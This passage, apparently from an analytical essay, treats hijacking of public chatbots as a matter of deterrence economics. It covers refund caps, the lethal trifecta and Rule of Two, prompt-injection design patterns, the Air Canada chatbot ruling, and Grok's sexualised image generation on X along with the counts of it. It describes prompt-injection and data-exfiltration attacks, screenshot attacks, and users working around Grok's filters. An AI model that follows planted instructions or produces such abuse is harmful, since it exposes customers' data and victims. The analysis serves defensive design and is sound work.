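Suppose a thief is considering asking a shop's bot to refund goods he never returned (all numbers are invented). The bot can refund any amount, so he asks for $2,000. He thinks he has a 2 per cent chance of success, so p·R is $40. Inventing a convincing story takes $5 worth of effort. He sees a 1 per cent chance of a $500 penalty, so q·S is another $5. He wants no audience, so A is zero. The attempt is worth $40 − $5 − $5 = $30 to him, so he tries.

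Now the shop limits the same bot to refunds of $20. The bot is as easy to fool as before, but p·R falls to 40 cents and the attempt is worth 0.40 − 5 − 5 = −$9.60. To cover his $10 in costs, the thief needs a chance of success of at least 10/R, which is 0.5 per cent for a $2,000 refund and 50 per cent for a $20 refund. The cap would deter him even if the bot were 20 times as easy to fool.

The cap is less effective once somebody publishes a trick. If copying it takes 20 cents' worth of effort and works four times in five, each attempt at a $20 refund is worth 16 − 0.20 − 5 = $10.80 to the copier. A crowd that makes 3,000 attempts in a weekend would collect $48,000. The shop needs a second cap on total refunds. If it allows $200 a day, the crowd gets at most $400 over the weekend, but honest customers will have to wait for staff once the day's limit is reached.

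The cap also determines how much work the bot saves. In the earlier example of a company with 400 consequential requests a month, suppose all of them are refunds and half are for $20 or less. A $20 cap lets the bot settle those 200, and staff need about 17 hours for the rest at five minutes each. If a $100 cap covers 90 per cent of requests, staff need just over three hours, but the chance of success a thief needs to break even falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An operator can calculate the staff time from its own refund records, but it has to guess the thief's break-even chance.

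### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A thief may want customers' data, which a spending cap doesn't protect. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal this data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can plant instructions that get the bot to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

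Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode that restricts the requests ChatGPT can send to other sites. Planted instructions can still distort its answers, but attackers have fewer ways to extract data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and recommended it only for people at higher risk.

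Leaks are harder to prevent in a support chat, because the person typing may be the attacker and the bot's replies go straight to him. The operator can more easily restrict which private data the bot can open. If the software gives the bot access only to the logged-in customer's records, a hijacker can get it to reveal only his own order history. This restriction barely inconveniences honest customers, except those who can't log in or are asking on a relative's behalf.

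Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea from data theft to harmful actions. It lists three properties: the bot processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. Meta advises that a bot have at most two of these in one session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions or the operator should have another reliable way to validate them. Bankrbot read public posts, controlled wallets and sent payments, so it had all three properties and apparently neither safeguard. Meta's own support assistant also had all three when the company released it widely about five months after publishing the rule, and it lacked the ownership check needed to validate its actions.

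Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected to a diagram in which Meta had marked it as safe to combine untrusted input with the power to change things. He pointed out that a bot without private data can still do damage. For example, users have turned social media bots on other people, and a bot needs no secrets to insult somebody in public. Meta itself warns that following the rule isn't sufficient, and that it doesn't cover less serious results such as misinformation in a reply.

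### Who confirms

Meta illustrates human approval with a public travel assistant that searches the web and can book trips. The assistant asks the traveller to confirm before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. This protects the traveller from instructions that someone else has hidden in a web page. But asking the user to confirm is pointless when the user is the attacker, such as someone trying to steal a refund. The approver has to be someone who would lose by the action, or who works for the company that would.

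Grok's wallet had no person who could confirm a payment. If Bankrbot had sent Grok a confirmation request, the same model that wrote the payment order would have generated the reply.

Even people with a reason to be careful often approve what they shouldn't. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Anthropic was making the case for its automatic check, and the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. An accountant approving real refunds would probably do better. Still, a confirmation step that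 catches about one bad action in seven offers weak protection, and people probably pay less attention the more often software interrupts them.

Asking staff to confirm only the refunds above a cap keeps those interruptions rare, but it makes customers with large claims wait longest.

### Keeping a stranger's words from choosing the action

A more thorough approach is to design the bot so that a stranger's text can't control what it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once the bot has read it.

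| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't read the results | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model settles its list of actions before it reads outside text | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide neatly |
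| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | A planner that can read what it is handling |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the outside text | Much the same flexibility as planning ahead |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the visitor's words before the model writes its reply | Replies that respond to details of the message |

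Several of these designs mainly protect an honest user from somebody else's text. Planning ahead, for example, doesn't help when the attack is in the user's own message, where most attacks on a public bot appear. For a furniture shop's support chat, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation.

An action selector limits the bot to a list of actions chosen by the operator. For example, the bot might only be able to link to the customer's last order, password settings or payment settings, so a hijacker who completely fools the model can only make it choose the wrong link. The protection is weaker if the list includes an action like "refund the last order", because a hijacker can still try to get the bot to choose it.

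Context minimisation allows freer answers. If a customer asks a car dealer's bot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search for current offers, discards the customer's message, and has the model write its reply from the search results. The demand for a discount never reaches the model that writes the quote. However, an instruction could survive in whatever the system keeps from the message. In another of the paper's examples, a medical bot summarises a patient's symptoms for later use, and the summary could carry an instruction with it. Replacing the free text with a form that accepts only set answers prevents this, but the form may have no option for an unusual complaint.

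The paper supports these designs by reasoning about ten imagined applications, and it doesn't test them with real customers. Reasoning gives strong support to the main security claim, since no wording can trigger an action that the software doesn't contain. How much usefulness the designs sacrifice is much less certain, because only a trial could show how many customers would give up on a bot that understood their request but had no matching action.

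### When a bot's promise binds the operator

A bot that can't make payments can still cost its operator money by making promises. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, though the case didn't involve hijacking. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the airline didn't accept applications after the trip, and it refused the refund.

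To show negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to establish that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the bot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

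Most hijackers would have trouble showing reasonable reliance. Someone who instructs a bot to agree to anything, and then gets it to agree to sell a car for $1, can hardly claim to have believed the offer. A hijacker who spent no money in reliance on the promise would also struggle to show a loss, since the tribunal awards damages to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. On this reasoning, R is close to zero for a promise that the hijacker dictated.

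The outcome is less predictable for a customer who notices that a bot gets refunds wrong and steers it towards a mistake in their favour. If the customer asks a plausible question and then buys something, the chat might look much like Moffatt's. The ruling also leaves room for other arguments. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a bot can make a contract, because Moffatt's claim concerned negligence. It rejected Air Canada's defence based on the airline's own terms partly because the airline never submitted the relevant ones. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

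Air Canada's bot linked to the correct official policy, but this did not protect the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It is safer for a bot to answer with extracts from the official text, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example bot does with medicine leaflets. A bot that showed Air Canada's policy in its original wording could not have invented a 90-day period, either by mistake or because a customer wanted one. It might still pick the wrong extract, and some customers would find the official wording hard to follow.

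### Free computing

Refund caps don't deter hijackers who want the bot's answers. A smaller model makes those answers less useful as a substitute for a coding subscription, and saves the operator money on legitimate conversations. But it gives customers worse help with complicated questions and may be easier to fool, as GPT-6 Luna was in OpenAI's tests. Being easier to fool matters less if the bot has little authority. The $20 cap cut the largest refund to a hundredth of its previous size, which more than offsets even Luna's 21-fold higher failure rate.

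Limiting only the length of answers can increase what a hijacker costs the operator. Suppose a hijacker wants a program that takes 3,000 tokens to write, and the bot starts each conversation with 2,000 tokens of instructions. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, writing the program in one answer costs the operator 13.6 cents. If the bot can write only 150 tokens at a time, the hijacker needs 20 answers, and the model has to reread the instructions and the growing conversation before each one. The program then costs the operator about 67 cents, almost five times as much, not counting the hijacker's own messages or any discount for repeated text.

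If a bot's answers are so short that getting one program takes 20 messages, someone typing by hand may give up long before the end, but software like ChipotlAI Max could send all 20 automatically. The bot therefore also needs a limit on the number of messages. A limit of 20 a day would give the hijacker at most one program a day. Short answers also deprive honest customers of longer explanations, such as instructions for assembling a wardrobe, unless the bot can link to a page that already contains them.

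Fixed replies remove this reward almost entirely. If staff write every answer in advance and the model only chooses among them, it can't write code or do algebra homework for a hijacker. The operator still pays each time the model chooses a reply, but the hijacker gets only information already available on the help page.

### Embarrassing words

Permission limits also don't stop hijackers who want the bot to say something funny or offensive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this a "screenshot attack" and consider it the largest problem for their furniture shop's bot, which otherwise mostly does what customers can already do on the website. *The Economist*, in a passage that Willison quotes, called the abuse of DPD's bot annoying rather than costly. That fairly describes the direct loss, but nobody has published an estimate of what the ridicule cost the company.

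These hijackers are after the value of the audience (A in the decision rule), and neither a smaller model nor a shorter answer lowers it much. A weak model can swear as well as a strong one. A 50-word limit rules out a long poem but not an insult, and the dealership's bot agreed to a ridiculous sale in a sentence or two.

Context minimisation lowers the reward more, because a search for delivery times leaves out any request for a rude poem. Fixed replies lower it the most. A hijacker could still ask an absurd question and post the mismatched answer, but the company would have approved every word of that answer. A separate topic check is weaker than either, as the furniture example shows. If the check has to accept or reject a whole message, a hijacker can combine a question about sofas with a request for an insult.

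Fixed replies would have prevented DPD's bot from writing a poem or swearing at Ashley Beauchamp, but an operator might give up a lot for this protection. The bot's failure to help provoked Beauchamp, and a bot with a short list of prepared answers would probably fail more customers in the same way. Some of them would complain in public, with screenshots of the bot repeating the same useless reply.

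## Design changes that remove the audience

An operator can change who sees a bot's replies instead of limiting what it can say. This lowers A, the value of the audience in the decision rule. It doesn't make the bot harder to fool, and it doesn't stop thieves, who would rather not have an audience.

### Four ways to keep a hijack out of sight

The simplest change is to answer privately. A reply account on social media could send its answer as a direct message, so that nobody else comes across the hijack or the wording that produced it. The hijacker can still post a screenshot, as people did with the Chevrolet dealership's bot and DPD's, but they have to find their own audience, which is harder for people with few followers. Someone with 40 followers who hijacks a bot in a popular thread can reach all the thread's readers, while a screenshot on their own account would reach their 40 followers,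 some of whom may think it is fake.

A bot can also be restricted to threads started by the person asking, or threads where the person who started them has invited it. This mostly protects third parties, because an attacker can otherwise make the bot reply under a victim's post, where the victim's friends will see it. The attacker could copy the post into a new thread but would lose those readers. The restriction would annoy people who use a bot to check someone else's claim. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites research that found this to be one of the main uses of Grok on X.

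Another option is to delay replies. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) describes Flagged Revisions, software that does this for Wikipedia edits. Edits from trusted users appear at once, while others wait in a queue for approval and readers see the last approved version. A reply account could likewise answer known customers immediately and delay its answers to new accounts.

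Delay also slows down imitators, who learn of a trick from seeing it work. Suppose each hijacked reply inspires two more successful hijacks ten minutes later. After an hour there would have been 127. If the bot held every reply for an hour, nobody would have seen the first one yet, and staff could still withdraw it. But honest customers would also wait an hour, and an answer about a cancelled flight may be useless by then.

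Deletion comes after the reply has appeared, so its effect depends on speed. Suppose a hijacked reply would eventually get 1,000 views, and half of the views still to come arrive in each hour. If the operator deletes the reply after t hours, it has had

1,000 × (1 − 2^(−t))

views. That is about 109 after ten minutes, 500 after an hour and 938 after four hours. Deleting the reply within ten minutes takes away nearly nine tenths of the audience, while deleting it after four hours takes away hardly any. This leaves out screenshots, which the hijacker can take as soon as the reply appears. However, nobody can check a screenshot against a reply that has gone, so a genuine hijack becomes almost as easy to doubt as a fake.

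### New York's painted subway cars

*Subway Graffiti in New York City* (Sloan-Howitt and Kelling, 1990) describes how the New York City Transit Authority took away vandals' audience in the 1980s. By 1984, graffiti covered every car in the subway. The painters wanted to "get up", which meant having their names seen all over the city as the trains ran. Police had identified about 500 of them, but the juvenile courts let them go. The train yards were too big to fence securely, and the painters cut through the wire. When the city made offenders clean the trains, they learned how to make graffiti that was harder to remove.

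In May 1984 the authority started its Clean Car Program with two trains. Once a car had entered the programme, staff had to clean off any new graffiti within two hours or take the car out of service. They enforced this even during the rush hour, when they pulled cars at least ten times in five years. The authority added more cars each year, and on 12 May 1989 it took the last painted car in its fleet of about 6,000 out of service for cleaning. During the programme, the number of cleaners rose from 691 to 1,622.

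Clean cars don't prove that the programme deterred anyone, because enough cleaners could keep the cars clean even if the painters never gave up. Arrests for graffiti and vandalism fell from 2,918 in 1984 to 1,088 in 1988, as we would expect if there were fewer painters, but the police had also stopped treating arrests as the measure of success. More convincing evidence comes from the train yards, where some painters broke in and painted cars that already had graffiti instead of the clean ones. They still wanted to paint, but apparently not on a car that wouldn't leave the yard until their name was removed.

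Police officers also rode the clean trains, worked undercover as cleaners and contacted the parents of repeat offenders. Staff improved the lighting in the yards and mended damaged fences within 24 hours. These measures made painting harder and riskier while the cleaning rule made it less rewarding, and Sloan-Howitt and Kelling had no similar subway without the rule for comparison. They give cleaning much of the credit because it undermined the painters' reason for painting. This is plausible, since the city had already tried arrests and fences without the cleaning rule.

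A bot's operator has less control than the Transit Authority had, because copies of a deleted reply can stay online, whereas passengers couldn't see a car held in a depot. Still, the Authority's approach of starting with two trains is worth imitating. An operator who can't check every reply promptly could start by checking all replies in one channel, so that hijackers there learn that their work never stays up.

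### Vandalism on Wikipedia

Software can remove vandalism much faster than a cleaning crew. On the English Wikipedia, the program ClueBot NG finds and undoes damaging edits. In the first half of 2011 it broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time, and Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as natural experiments. While it was down, other parts of Wikipedia's quality control eventually caught the bad edits, but the time it took to undo edits almost doubled.

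The study measured how quickly vandalism disappears, not whether quick removal discourages vandals. Measuring deterrence would have required comparing how much people vandalised Wikipedia with and without the program. Even that comparison might have missed a real effect, because vandals who had given up would not have known that the program was down. With bots too, quick deletion deters only people who know about it, so an operator might do well to announce it.

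Some evidence on deterrence comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) analysed 412 million comments using a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that narrowly crossed the moderation software's threshold for action with comments that narrowly missed it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in what people do next probably comes from the software's action.

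In Facebook threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. The person whose comment was deleted also broke fewer rules for some time, and this lasted longer than any drop in how much they commented. Deletion therefore seems to have discouraged rule-breaking without driving people away from the site. Hiding a comment, which makes it less visible without removing it, had only small effects that could easily have been due to chance.

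This is some evidence against the idea that vandals mainly want readers, because hiding a comment also reduces its readership. Perhaps hidden comments still have enough readers to satisfy vandals. Deletion may also work for another reason, such as stopping a quarrel before anyone replies with another insult. People who insult each other under a news story have different motives from people who want a funny screenshot, so the Facebook results are only a rough guide to how deletion would affect the hijacking of a bot.

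### Did Grok's users hijack it?

The best-measured case of a public bot losing much of its audience is Grok's image editing on X, though it stretches the word "hijacking" because people were asking for what the feature allowed. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it did. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, points out that simple requests were enough.

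Whether these users were hijackers depends on what the operator wanted Grok to do. X's terms prohibited sexualised content made without consent, but Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, promoted image editing with joke pictures of a similar kind. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reported that two state attorneys general were suing several of his companies. If Grok had a mode built to produce nudity, as they allege, many of these users were doing roughly what the operator had in mind, and "hijacker" is the wrong word for them. The women in the photographs were victims either way. We can still learn something about audiences from the case, because X's response changed who could see the results.

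### The surge and the restrictions

AI Forensics reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates X's new feature for altering real photographs to 29 December. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. By the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

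Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images Grok posted over 24 hours around 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026).

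Fontana and colleagues suggest that X was so different because it reduced the steps needed to humiliate someone with a fake image. Previously, a person had to find a tool, get a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere. On X the photograph was often already there, and one reply to it both made the image and published it. AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. A bot that didn't reply in strangers' threads would have left most of these requests unanswered, along with the harmless ones.

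On 9 January (still the evening of 8 January in America, the date The New York Times gives), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced a wider block, described in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop all users from generating such images where they are illegal.

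Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images in Grok's public replies. After the wider block, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. AI Forensics found that about half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent.

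On 9 January, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images in Grok's own app without subscribing. Later that month, Conger and colleagues found that the app and Grok's website still let people make sexual content in private. According to AI Forensics, some of this content was far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X.

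In February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported a test in which nine of its journalists gave Grok pictures of people and told it that those people did not consent. Grok still sometimes sexualised the pictures. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit material.

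For people without a subscription, the paywall worked much like a switch to private replies. They could no longer get Grok to post an abusive image under somebody's photograph, but they could still make one in the app and post it themselves. This made publishing a separate step again. It probably spared victims some harm, even if it deterred no one, because an image that stays on one person's phone doesn't reach the victim's friends and colleagues.

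### An hour in January and five weeks in spring

The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, collected requests to Grok for one hour on 7 January, two days before the paywall. Its report *Grok’d* analyses 1,625 of them. Of these, 1,168 concerned images of women, and 98 per cent of those were sexualised. About two thirds of the other 457, which concerned men, were sexualised, and many were meant to humiliate the man or turn him into a racial caricature.

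More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were near-identical, as we would expect if people copied requests they had seen in public threads. CIR concluded that X could quickly stop much of the abuse by blocking certain phrases. It also warned that people would find ways around such a filter, and on 9 January its analysts took 15 minutes to identify two workarounds already in use.

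Fontana and colleagues collected a much larger sample from 19 February to 27 March, after both restrictions. At random times, ten research accounts visited the page that lists Grok's replies, gathering about two million conversations. Of these, the researchers could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A language model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked them all by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

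A further 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Abusive images may well be common among these. If all of them were abusive, the share would rise to 5.8 per cent, almost double the estimate.

Users asked for swimwear, the clothing X had named in its announcement, in only 5.2 per cent of the confirmed conversations. In far more, they asked for other changes that made the picture more revealing, often through a series of small edits. Users may have learned to avoid the obvious request, but nobody sorted the January requests into the same categories, so we can't tell. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check the whole conversation before an image appears, because each edit may look harmless on its own.

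Such a check would have to be mostly automatic. During the surge, Grok's account posted about 490,000 images a day. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, X would have needed about 170 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At the late December rate, before the surge, 12 would have been enough. Staff who can keep up with the queue in an ordinary week may fall behind when a trick goes viral, unless the bot stops producing replies once the queue is full.

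### Why nobody can subtract these figures

The table shows why the difference between the early and later figures can't be taken as the effect of the restrictions. It includes an estimate that Conger and colleagues report alongside their own, made by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
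| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, around 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% of images; 6,700 an hour |
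| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Requests that matched keywords | 1,625 requests |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it | About 3% of image conversations |

The drop from Oh's 85 per cent to Fontana and colleagues' 3 per cent may overstate how well the restrictions on Grok worked. Oh's figure is more than double Conger and colleagues' 41 per cent, though both describe Grok before any restriction. Much of that gap must come from differences in what they counted as sexualised and how they collected the images. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition than either, counting an image only if the user had explicitly asked for it to be sexualised.

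The totals also differ. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 per cent of Grok's output, it was posting about 7,900 an hour. Conger and colleagues' total averages more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have counted on quieter days or captured only some of the posts. CIR counted requests instead of images, and found only those that matched its keywords, so its figure of 1,625 requests in an hour doesn't show that abuse had fallen since Oh's count. Because of the keyword search, its sample also can't show what share of all requests were abusive.

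The share of images that are abusive can fall while the number of victims' pictures in circulation rises. Half of 20,000 images is 10,000, but 3 per cent of a million is 30,000. Nobody has published a total for February and March to go with the 3 per cent reported by Fontana and colleagues, who state that they can't determine whether the abuse had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

The two AI Forensics samples come closest to a proper before-and-after comparison, because the same organisation looked for the same thing both times. They leave little doubt that the public account's output changed in the first half of January, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. The second sample was taken after the paywall but no later than the day X announced the wider block, and X may have been tightening Grok's filters before the announcement.

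### Price, traceability and audience changed together

The paywall changed three terms of the decision rule. It raised c, because people had to pay for a subscription, which one user told Nolan had cost her $8 a month. It raised q, the chance of being identified, because subscribers normally have a payment card on file. It also lowered A for anyone who didn't subscribe, because the free app showed the image only to that person.

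Judging roughly from the AI Forensics figures, the loss of free users probably wasn't the only reason that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell. Before the paywall, verified users made 22 per cent of Grok's images on X, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If verified users had carried on as before and nobody new had subscribed, the number of public images would have fallen by 78 per cent, but the share showing people in minimal clothing would have stayed at around half, unless subscribers had always asked for different things from everyone else. That share fell below 10 per cent after the paywall.

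AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign of new safeguards. Subscribers may also have become more cautious after Musk warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who upload it, and after several governments opened investigations. Some people may have got bored with the joke.

It is also unclear how much the paywall helped identify anyone. CIR argued that a banned subscriber would find it much harder to come back under another name, although it noted that X also accepted payment in cryptocurrency. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had turned into explicit images, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

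Fontana and colleagues' results support her point to some extent. They found 839 users with at least one confirmed case, weeks after X had limited the feature to subscribers. Unless some got around the paywall, these users had paid and X could probably have traced them, yet they still made their requests in public. Price and traceability clearly didn't stop everyone, but the results don't show that the paywall failed, because the people it deterred wouldn't appear in the sample.

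X could have done more with the traceability it had gained. Nine users accounted for 20 per cent of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed case, and none had come back with a new account, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45 per cent) would not have happened. The rest were users' first confirmed cases, which only a check before posting could have stopped.

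To measure the effect of removing the audience, X would have to change that alone. It could make Grok's replies private for a random group of free users, keep them public for everyone else, and compare how many abusive requests each group made. Giving either group the images would be wrong, so Grok would have to refuse every such request while X counted them. People would soon stop asking a bot that always refused, but their first requests would still show whether they were less interested without an audience.

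The most useful missing figure is the number of people who moved to the app or the website after the paywall. It would show whether they mainly wanted the images or wanted others to see them, although a low number could also mean that they didn't care enough to open another app. Only xAI could count them. Every estimate of what Grok produced on X depends on replies that outsiders could see, and X had refused Fontana and colleagues' request for official access to its data in late 2025. Moving a bot's replies out of public view removes the hijackers' audience, but it also leaves outsiders without the evidence they need to check whether the abuse has stopped.

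## Whether blocked attackers move to other bots

After X restricted Grok's public replies, Grok's app and website still produced sexual images, so anyone who mainly wanted the images could get them there. Critics of situational prevention have long argued that blocked offenders always move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. In their view, a burglar who finds one house locked tries the next, so locks affect only who gets burgled. If the critics are right about bots, a shop that pays for a filter or a login sends its hijackers to shops that haven't.

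The argument assumes that people have a fixed amount of mischief they will do somewhere. Under the decision rule, a blocked hijacker moves to another bot only if it offers enough to outweigh the effort of finding and trying it. Protecting some targets can also reduce offences against others, which is the opposite of displacement and is called diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives two reasons for it. Offenders may not know where a new measure stops and so overestimate the risk elsewhere, as when a prankster refused by three shops' bots assumes that every shop's bot now refuses. They may also decide that this kind of crime is no longer worth the effort.

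### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluators had looked for more than one kind of movement, so there were more than 570 checks in total. Displacement was found in 26 per cent of them, and diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the intended target, in 27 per cent.

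The table groups these results by the five kinds of displacement in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* and gives an invented bot example of each.

| What changes | Example with bots | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A user leaves a bot's public account for its app | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Offence | Someone who can't get a refund settles for a rude poem | 140 | 36 | 22 |
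| Target | A visitor gives up on a shoe shop's bot and tries a bank's | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Method | An attacker hides text in a product review instead of typing it | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | A thief waits until the staff who read the logs have gone home | 31 | 11 | 5 |

The 26 per cent is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison between the increase in crime nearby and the reduction in the protected area. In those, when crime did move nearby, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

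These results are less reassuring for bot operators than the totals suggest. Nearly half the checks were for movement to another place, usually next to the protected one, and diffusion was more common than displacement only in that group. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 84 times (28 per cent) and diffusion 52 times (17 per cent). Those 300 are more relevant to a support chat, which has no physical surroundings.

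According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each study contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish whether either had occurred. Some offenders may also have moved to places or crimes that the studies didn't measure, such as another police district or internet fraud.

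Later reviews have mostly agreed with the first. A 2012 update again found that diffusion was about as likely as movement to nearby places. Reviews of police work at crime hot spots reached similar conclusions. One of them covered 65 studies, but only 40 per cent of those reported on displacement. Like the first review, the later ones mainly provide evidence about movement over short distances.

### The weighted displacement quotient

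A count of studies can't tell an operator how much of its own success came at somebody else's expense. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient:

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of offences against the protected target, B is the number against its likely substitutes, and C is the number against a control group that neither the measure nor the displaced offenders should affect. The 0 and 1 mark periods before and after the measure was introduced. Dividing by C removes any general rise or fall in offending.

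Suppose a shop adds a login to its bot, and hijacking attempts fall from 100 a month to 40 (all numbers are invented). Attempts on similar shops' bots rise from 50 to 65, while attempts on a control group stay at 200. The formula's numerator is 65/200 − 50/200 = 0.075, and its denominator is 40/200 − 100/200 = −0.3. The quotient is 0.075 ÷ −0.3 = −0.25, so the increase at the other shops offsets a quarter of the first shop's reduction. The net reduction is 60 − 15 = 45 attempts a month.

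A quotient below −1 would mean the other shops lost more than the first one gained. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. If attempts on the other shops had fallen from 50 to 35, the quotient would have been +0.25.

The control group can change the answer. Suppose a trick went viral that month and attempts on the control group rose from 200 to 260, an increase of 30 per cent. Attempts on the similar shops also rose by 30 per cent, so the top of the formula would be zero. The 15 extra attempts there would look like part of a general increase, not evidence that attackers had moved.

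The formula works only if the measure reduced attempts on the protected bot relative to the control group. If those attempts had risen instead, the denominator would be positive, and a rise at the other shops would also give a positive quotient, which would look like diffusion.

Counts of attempts also vary by chance. If attempts arrive independently, two monthly counts of around 50 or 60 will differ by 15 or more about one time in six, even when nothing has changed. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) applied the quotient to crime around rebuilt public housing in Washington and Milwaukee, and recommended it for its simplicity, but only as a description. The results consistently pointed to diffusion in Washington, but in Milwaukee they depended on which areas and periods Cahill compared.

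### Deepfakes after a new law and a closure

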